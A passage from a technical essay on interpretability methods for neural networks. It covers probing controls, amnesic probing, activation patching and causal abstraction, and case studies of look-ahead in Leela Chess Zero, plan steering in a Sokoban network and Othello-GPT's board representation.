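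This explanation also exposes a weakness in the control task. If the activations make words easy to recognise, they make the control task easier too, so the control doesn't measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74% on random labels. That score made the method look like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues rightly say that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell what the probe is exploiting. They take high selectivity to show that the network genuinely encodes the property, but it rules out only the shortcut that the control imitates.

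The control therefore has to match the shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same step the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same step. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control. For liberties in Go, the control could be a random label that depends only on the number of stones in a group.

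McGrath and colleagues used a weaker control, in which the target for each position was a random number. The numbers for different positions are unrelated, so even a very flexible probe should fail on new positions. The control can detect a faulty test procedure, but it can't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it still combines its inputs in many new ways, some of which may help a probe. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each block has 16,384 activations, so a probe on a block of an untrained network receives more than twice as many numbers as a probe on the raw board.

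The baseline can be surprisingly high. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, a linear probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech, only 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's trained second layer. The gap in selectivity was much larger, with 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, so the probe probably relied much more on recognising words when the network was untrained.

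### Removing the information

A probe can pass all these tests and still read information that the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, check for this with a removal test like Harding's. They train a linear probe, erase the direction it uses, train another probe on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does better than giving the most common answer. To erase a direction w from the activations h, they calculate

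h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If h is (5, 5) and w is (3, 4), then w·h is 35 and w·w is 25. The new activations are (5, 5) − 1.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), and the old probe's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 for this and every other input.

Elazar and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions, to allow for the damage that any erasure does. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. In the first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it started at about 94%:

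| Information removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

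The probes easily detected phrase boundaries (always giving the more common answer would score about 59%). Removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt performance when BERT could see the word, which is a clear case of decodable information that the rest of the network did not need. When the word was hidden, the same removal lowered performance by about one point. Removing phrase boundaries from middle layers also did some harm.

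Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on poor evidence, that BERT uses grammatical relations. They had to erase 738 directions, almost everything in the layer, and random erasure did nearly as much damage. With the word hidden, both kinds of erasure left the same accuracy, 4.67%, and by their own rule equal accuracy is no evidence of use. They also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, but with six properties they could have detected only a very strong one.

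The method removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring 6 to 13 points lower than before. So when erasure does not hurt the model's performance, later layers may still have rebuilt the information and used it.

### Limiting the probe

A simpler way to stop a probe from doing the computing itself is to shrink it. Hewitt and Liang reduced a probe with one hidden layer from 1,000 hidden units to 10. It still scored 97.2% on parts of speech, but its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Using less training data and penalizing large weights also helped sometimes. Dropout, the most popular method, switches off random units during training, and it mostly didn't help. Linear probes were the most selective and needed the least adjustment.

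But a small probe can miss information that the activations contain. On the harder task of identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 89.0% and a neural-network probe scored 92.3%. The extra accuracy could come from the neural-network probe's own computation or from information that the simplest probe can't read, and selectivity alone doesn't show which.

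### Properties that go together

Limiting the probe doesn't help when the network represents something that is only correlated with the chosen property. Testing the probe on inputs where one is present without the other can reveal this problem, and recent work on language models shows that probes often fail this test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the history of probes for whether a statement is true. These probes worked on statements like those in their training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that they failed on simple negations. Adding "not" to a statement should have reversed the answer of a probe that had found truth.

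*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes that detect harmful requests. A probe trained on one model worked about as well on two of its successors, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35°. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a method that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe can therefore work consistently across models while detecting a different property from the intended one.

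One reason may be that probes combine signals from many parts of a model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a small Llama model contribute to probes for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. Some parts are specific to the concept, but others respond to general features of language, including one that responds to common English function words.

### What a failed probe shows

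A linear probe can fail on information that the network could easily use. Suppose two units are each either 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the property is whether exactly one unit is on. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. Yet a later layer with two ReLU units could compute the property exactly:

max(0, h₁ − h₂) + max(0, h₂ − h₁)

Elazar and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that information can't be used if a probe does no better than chance. That inference is more reasonable just before the output, where little computation remains, but it fails in the middle of a network.

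A probe that has to rely on few activations can miss information even when it is in a linear form. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is positive at the opposing queen's square when a player can capture the queen, and zero everywhere else. Adding up the channel's values over all 64 squares would always show whether the queen can be captured. A probe trained to use few weights may read only the squares where queens are most often in danger, and miss threats to queens on other squares.

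A probe may also fail because the property was badly chosen. Probes trained on AlphaZero's activations did poorly at predicting Stockfish's overall score for threats but well at predicting particular threats, such as the capture of a queen. AlphaZero may score threats differently from Stockfish, so the result doesn't show that it has no concept of threats.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess transformer for six concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights. The transformer plays at grandmaster level without search. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" and that the network no longer tracks a basic concept.

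Probe accuracy does fall in later layers, but probes of AlphaZero showed a similar fall, and McGrath and colleagues noted that the network could have already used the information or stored it differently. High accuracy in the early layers is also poor evidence of human-like concepts, because these layers are closest to the raw board and the probes may have computed much of the answer themselves.

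Lomasov and colleagues' most flexible probe missed information that a simpler one found. The flexible probe, which read all the activations in a layer together, scored only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, while the simpler one scored 77% to 86%. The flexible probe probably had too little data, because it took about 81,000 activations as input and had at most 1,500 positions to learn from.

The same problem affects their second claim, that the network relies on memorised patterns. They tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, and accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 points, depending on the concept and the probe. The probes were trained on ordinary chess, so the probes may have failed rather than the network. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did worse still, but they had just 240 positions.

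The claim that "the network has no concept of X" would need much broader evidence. Probes of several kinds would need to fail at every layer, even with plenty of data, and the same probes would need to succeed on an equally difficult property that the network is known to encode. Probe results can also depend on the network's inputs. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied an eight-layer network that takes a player's rating as an input and imitates play at that level. Raising the rating moved the computation behind knight forks almost one layer deeper on average, so a probe at a fixed layer could fail at one rating and succeed at another.

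## Changing activations to test what a network uses

A probe can't show whether the rest of the network uses the information it finds. To test that, researchers change some activations while the network processes an input, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this by erasing information from BERT. Other researchers switch off parts of the network, push activations in a chosen direction, or replace them with activations from another input.

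### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation switches off part of a network. The experimenter picks a component, such as an attention head, replaces its output with zeros, and checks whether the network can still do the task. But zero is not a neutral value, since it is very unusual for a unit that normally stays close to 5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the unit's average over many inputs.

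In steering, the experimenter chooses a direction w that she associates with some property, often taken from a linear probe's weights. She then replaces the activations h with h + αw, where α is a strength she chooses. If the network uses that direction to represent the property, the output should change as if the property had changed.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry several facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation might disrupt any of these. To find the components that deal with the landmark, an experimenter can do the following:

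1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. See how far the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat this for every other component of interest.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that differs between the two sentences. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate information about the language. Patching doesn't detect components that respond the same way to both sentences, even if the model can't answer without them.

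### Measuring the effect

Researchers call the ordinary input clean and the altered one corrupted. When they copy corrupted activations into a clean run, they can express the result as a normalised effect:

effect = (patched − clean) / (corrupted − clean)

Suppose a Go network estimates its lead in points. On the clean board, one of its groups has nine liberties and the estimate is +12. On the corrupted board, the group has two liberties and the estimate is −28. The experimenter copies one component's activations from the corrupted board into the clean run, and the estimate becomes −8:

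(−8 − 12) / (−28 − 12) = −20 / −40 = 50%

An effect of 0% would mean the estimate stayed at +12, and 100% would mean it fell to −28. If the estimate rose to +16, the effect would be −10%, because the patch moved the output away from its corrupted value. This can happen when a component normally works against the clean answer. If the estimate fell to −36, the effect would be 120%, meaning the patch lowered it more than corrupting the whole board did, perhaps because other components partly compensate when they also receive the corrupted input. Percentages can also become huge simply because the clean and corrupted outputs are almost equal, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

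Other researchers use the scale differently. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) copy clean activations into a corrupted run, so 100% means the patch fully restored the clean output. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, a value of 1 means the patch removed the model's preference between two answers.

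Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect of a change by the difference between the scores for the two competing answers. The probability of the right answer can fail to reveal components that work against that answer, because in a corrupted run this probability may already be close to zero and can hardly fall further.

### Necessary and sufficient components

Copying a component's activations from a corrupted run into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, because the behaviour should break if it depends on the clean activations. The component is sufficient if the reverse, copying its clean activations into a corrupted run, restores the behaviour. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

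Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three units. The clean input turns both A and B on, the corrupted input turns both off, and C depends on them:

| | Corrupted A copied into the clean run | Clean A copied into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C switches off | C stays off |
| C needs only one of them | C stays on | C switches on |

If C needs both A and B, A is necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of them, A is sufficient but not necessary, and an experimenter who tests only for necessary components would wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

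Language models contain backups that work like the second case. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers ablate one of these heads, others that normally contribute little become active and partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. If a head normally adds 2 to the score for "Mary", ablating it would lower the score by only 0.6. To measure the head's full contribution, researchers have to disable the backups as well.

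Tests of sufficiency can make one component look like the whole mechanism. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to restore the answer, but only because the head had already copied the information about "Nobel" in the clean run.

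### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can also test a proposed algorithm. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and somebody claims that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. The claim also specifies which activations hold S. The test takes two inputs:

1. For 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. For 4, 7 and 6, S is 11 and the answer is 17.
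3. If the algorithm processes the first input but takes S from the second, it gives 11 + 3 = 14.
4. The experimenter makes the matching swap in the network, by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from the second run into the first.

If the claim is right, the network should answer 14, which answers neither original question. If the activations held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they held only the second, it would be 1 + 7 + 3 = 11.

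This is an interchange intervention. Many researchers use the term for any activation patching, but it is most informative when an algorithm predicts the result. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if swapping its variables correctly predicts the effect of swapping the matching activations, for every variable and every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the prediction is right. They must also limit how complicated the matching between variables and activations can be, because the standard is provably far too easy to meet otherwise.

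Wu's relay is specific enough to test this way. If someone found the activations that hold each stone's own liberty count and raised one stone's count by one, the total at a distant stone should rise by one on an open chain. On a closed ring, it should rise by two, because the extra liberty arrives from both sides.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally combines its network with a tree search, as KataGo does, but the network can also play alone by choosing the move it assigns the highest probability after one pass through its layers. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess and solves puzzles that people solve by working out several moves in advance. In a forum post about the research, Jenner recalls that before looking inside the network, he was fairly convinced that any network this strong had to do something like search.

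This interpretation was a plausible guess, but the network might instead have learned an enormous number of tactical patterns. Jenner and his colleagues therefore looked for something more specific than search, which they call look-ahead. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves along a line of play and uses them to choose its current move. To count as searching, it would also have to compare several lines.

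#### The puzzles

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move, which is the third (counting each player's turn as a move), while choosing the first.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch a single square at a single layer. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a much weaker network doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted board by moving, adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference between the boards would mainly affect whatever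 makes Leela stronger.

#### What the interventions showed

They measured each effect as the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to the probability falling from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remained after excluding this square, the first move's destination and the altered square. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

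The information then has to reach the square where the network decides on its first move. Of the network's 360 attention heads, one in layer 12 had by far the largest effect when patched. This head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. For each board position, an attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares (64 × 64). Setting the one weight that links these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

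Jenner and colleagues also found heads that link squares the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses these to work out the consequences of the third move. In puzzles that continue beyond that move, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square it moves to. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same with heads for other pieces, or with a random square, made little difference.

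The researchers modelled their probe for the third move on the head in layer 12. It was 92% accurate, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Together, the interventions and the probe make a strong case that Leela's network represents the third move in these puzzles and that its choice of move depends on that representation.

The case is much weaker for ordinary play. The selected puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner says the mechanisms seem far less common in random positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices like the knight on g6. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

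#### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz repeated the analysis on longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves share a destination. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. The seventh move was close to the limit, since probes decoded it poorly, though better than on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third, apparently whenever the moves formed the right pattern of destinations. This suggests the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. But the head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and in some types of three-move puzzle no single head had a strong effect.

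Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. He collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the destination of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, so it is some evidence for a narrow kind of search, although two lines are very few compared with the thousands of positions a chess engine searches.

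#### Correct solutions that the network overrides

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues read the move probabilities after each layer by skipping the contributions of all later layers, and in this way found the 8,648 puzzles whose solutions disappear before the final output. Haoxing Du had earlier used a version of this method to study how Leela Zero reads ladders.

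Jenner and colleagues' interventions gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, zeroing the single weight in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the network had looked ahead, and the result still slightly affected its answer, but something else had outweighed it. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

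Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe moves in general. They steered the network in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

The steering shows that changing this preference can reverse the network's choice. It is weaker evidence that the preference was suppressing a solution the network had already found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved without it, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Sacrifices and attacks tend to be good moves in puzzles, so a push towards aggressive play could help whether or not an earlier layer had found the solution. The last layer also improves the network's play overall, raising its rating in the researchers'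 internal tournament from 1670 to 2268.

Even so, these puzzles show why it is risky to infer a mechanism from a failure. Someone who saw only the final moves would probably conclude that Leela had missed the checkmate. KataGo's mistake about rings could be similar.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

In the discussion below Jenner's post, a commenter objected that none of this distinguishes look-ahead from recognising patterns that span several moves. In the knight sacrifice, the network might have learned that a knight move to g6 is good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. It would gradually learn the exceptions too, such as that the sacrifice fails if a black knight guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would impair its play just as much. The commenter thought these methods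 couldn't separate the two explanations even in principle.

Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general methods lie on a continuum. A network might memorise the pattern for these exact squares, or also recognise its mirror image, or apply it to any piece that can be captured on g6, and so on, up to a fully general method. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, noting that the same attention heads matter in a wide range of positions, which would be surprising if each tactic had its own memorised rule.

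The commenter answered that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some clear cases of pattern recognition would produce the same experimental results. This is correct, but the results do make the narrowest kind of memorisation unlikely. Cruz's finding that one head responds to similar patterns at different depths is further evidence of a shared mechanism. Cruz nevertheless accepts that his experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

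The commenter also proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but removing one tactic from the examples used for predicting checkmate. A network that looks ahead could still recognise the mate by following its own moves to the end, whereas one that relies on memorised patterns would not have learned to connect that tactic with checkmate. Jenner expected that a narrow tactic would carry over anyway if both predictions shared most of the network, so success would be hard to interpret, and failure would be more informative.

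Of the four claims about representation, the chess experiments support the claim about use much better than the claim about algorithm. They support Jenner's original guess only in part. Leela's network does something search-like in some difficult positions, but nobody has shown how much of its strength comes from this. Jenner was surprised how easy it was to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about how the network does it.

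### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Most of the chess interventions remove information and make the correct move less likely. Bush and colleagues attempted the harder task of inserting a particular plan into their Sokoban-playing network to see whether the network would carry it out.

The probes read two things for each square, the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either answer can also be "never". For each possible answer, a linear probe has a vector of weights in the same space as the network's activations, so adding that vector to the activations for a square should make the network represent that answer there.

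The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Left alone, the network takes the short one. To change its plan, they did the following:

1. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route at every step of the game.
2. They added the direction that leads onto the long route to that route's first square, and stopped once the player or box had gone that way.
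3. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

They tried this on 200 levels in which the player had to take the longer route and 200 in which it had to push a box along one. As a control, they added random directions of about the same size:

| Layer changed | Player's route: probe directions | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random |
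|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the network avoid it. The results for boxes in layer 3 are the most convincing, since random changes almost never produced the long route there. After an intervention, the probes also showed new plans on squares the researchers had not changed, which suggests that the network computed the rest of the route itself.

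Other evidence connects these representations to planning. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept computing. The representations also developed at about the same time in training as the network began to benefit from waiting. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

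The evidence that a network plans is stronger in Sokoban than in chess, because the researchers could choose a plan and predict the behaviour that followed. But they wrote that plan into the network, so the interventions don't show how it normally finds one.

### Could the changed states be artificial?

A common objection to all these methods is that they may put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The change in output might then show only how a damaged network behaves. Zeroing a component is the most obvious example, and *reward-lens* warns users about it for this reason.

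Zhang and Nanda found signs of the problem when they corrupted sentences in two ways, by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word and by swapping the word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In a larger version of GPT-2, noise made one group of middle layers look especially important for recalling facts, with a peak two to five times as high as with swapped words. In GPT-2 small, noise made an early head that helps to complete sentences about Mary and John appear to do harm. They suggest that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour, and they recommend swapping words because this produces inputs that the model could encounter.

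Patching from a real input weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. When Jenner and colleagues patched h4, its activations came from one chess position and those of the other 63 squares came from another. That combination might not arise from any single board. Every patching experiment creates such a mixture, because it changes one thing and keeps the rest.

Controls are a better reply to the objection that changing activations puts the network in an artificial state. If that were the whole explanation, similar changes elsewhere should do similar damage, but patching activations at other chess squares had much less effect. Specific predictions help even more, because a damaged network might well play badly but is unlikely to push a box along the route the researchers chose, or to answer 14 when an algorithm predicts 14.

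Even a successful prediction can mislead, however, when researchers patch only one direction in the activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows how a direction can combine two unrelated parts. One part differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. A network with two units is enough to illustrate this:

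- The first unit is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but later layers ignore it.
- The second unit is 0 for both inputs, and the output is equal to its value.

The activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and the output is 0 either way. Now the experimenter patches from A into B, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This means moving B's activations along the diagonal until the sum of the two units matches A's. The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so each unit rises by 1, and the result is

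(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1 because the patch has switched on a unit that neither input activates. The network ignores the difference between A and B, although the change in output makes it look as if the network uses the diagonal to tell them apart.

The experimenter could discover this by patching both units together. That would give (1, 0), a state that A produces, and the output would stay at 0. She could also check whether the second unit ever reaches 1 on real inputs. The same checks are useful for steering, which also moves activations along a chosen direction and may push them well outside their normal range.

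## Othello networks: when internal and behavioural evidence disagree

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes and interventions suggest that it tracks the state of the board, but some behavioural tests of similar networks suggest that those networks have no coherent model of the game. Researchers using either kind of evidence ask whether such a network has a "world model", so their answers seem to conflict.

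In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours along whole lines, and a disc's colour can change many times during a game.

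### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, treated each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained the network to predict the next word without giving it the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one copy on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

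On new games, the synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. This behaviour could mean that the network tracks the board, or that it has learned surface statistics, a long list of correlations between moves, without representing the board.

Li and colleagues first tested whether the network had memorised whole games, the crudest version of the second guess. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy of the network without any games that began with it. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but the network could still rely on correlations that hold after any opening.

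They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. On the synthetic network, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, or about one wrong square on a board of 64, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. Their lowest error rate on the championship network was 9.4%, or about six wrong squares.

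To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose a square whose disc should change colour.
2. They adjusted the activations in small steps towards values from which the probe would read the new colour.
3. They repeated this at each later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the old colour.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves.

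In 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Each wrong move counts as two errors, an illegal move included and a legal move missed, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised what follows such a board, so this is strong evidence that it uses the decoded board representation.

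### A probe built on the wrong description

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this failure to the labels. Their linear probes for black, white and empty were right at most 75% of the time. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it was, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

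A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce this product. A linear probe could therefore read whose disc it is but not its colour, while a probe with a hidden layer could compute the colour from m and t. The 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 77%.

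The new description also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method and 2.73 with no edit. The researchers also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network computes its board in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

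Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, but their conclusion about the form of the representation depended on the terms they used to label the pieces. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the network barely represented the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" are the obvious labels, since the rules treat the two colours alike.

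They also point out that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how we describe what it represents. Suppose a network calculates gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly.

### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board appears only in the later layers, where the earlier layers can't use it.

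Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square stays occupied once a player has moved there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass along information about which squares players have used. A probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them.

The colours are harder. In 2024, researchers traced how the network computes them and found many small rules, each tied to one area of the board. For example, one unit responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may be "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The researchers also found 610 units that respond almost only to patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was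 that the network computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

One reader objected that a compact algorithm might also look like a collection of local rules inside a network. A short program can use a few loops to check every square in every direction. If a machine ran all these checks at once, an observer would find many separate local checks and no loops. Local rules alone therefore don't show that there is no algorithm. A better question is whether a short recipe could generate the whole list of rules. If one recipe had produced them all, we would expect the A4 rule to apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It doesn't, which is slight evidence against such a recipe.

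The network doesn't always seem to need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board did. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves, and the board contributes even when it is not the only source.

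### Similar features in other models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic data, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 20,000 synthetic games, the error rates were between 24% and 42%. Models pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than models trained from scratch.

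When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates on the full synthetic data rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard describe this as a test of planning. But a legal second move requires only a correct board after the first move, not strategy, so the result could equally mean that the models represent the board less reliably than their single-move results suggest.

For their main argument, they looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer activations into another's. They did not use probes, because a probe may pick up accidental correlations. The aligned activations were very similar, in some cases even when the map was learned without matching pairs of positions. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probe results.

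The seven models Yuan and Søgaard compared all learned to predict the same moves, and the final layer is where they prepare those predictions. Their final-layer activations could therefore be similar because they contain the same list of likely moves, whether or not the models computed that list from a representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard also report that the activations reflect the board's spatial layout, but neighbouring squares tend to become legal at similar times, so the statistics of legal moves could produce some of that layout too. Unlike Li and colleagues' edits, these comparisons don't test whether any model uses a representation of the board.

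### Testing for a board from outside

Naming one legal move can be a very easy test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Every column is a legal move until it is full, so a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would be right in more than 99% of positions.

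They based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, comparing whole continuations instead of single moves. Their test has two parts:

- **Compression.** Take two sequences that lead to the same board. Sample 30 continuations that the network considers possible after one of them, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. The network passes only if it considers all 30 possible after the other sequence too.
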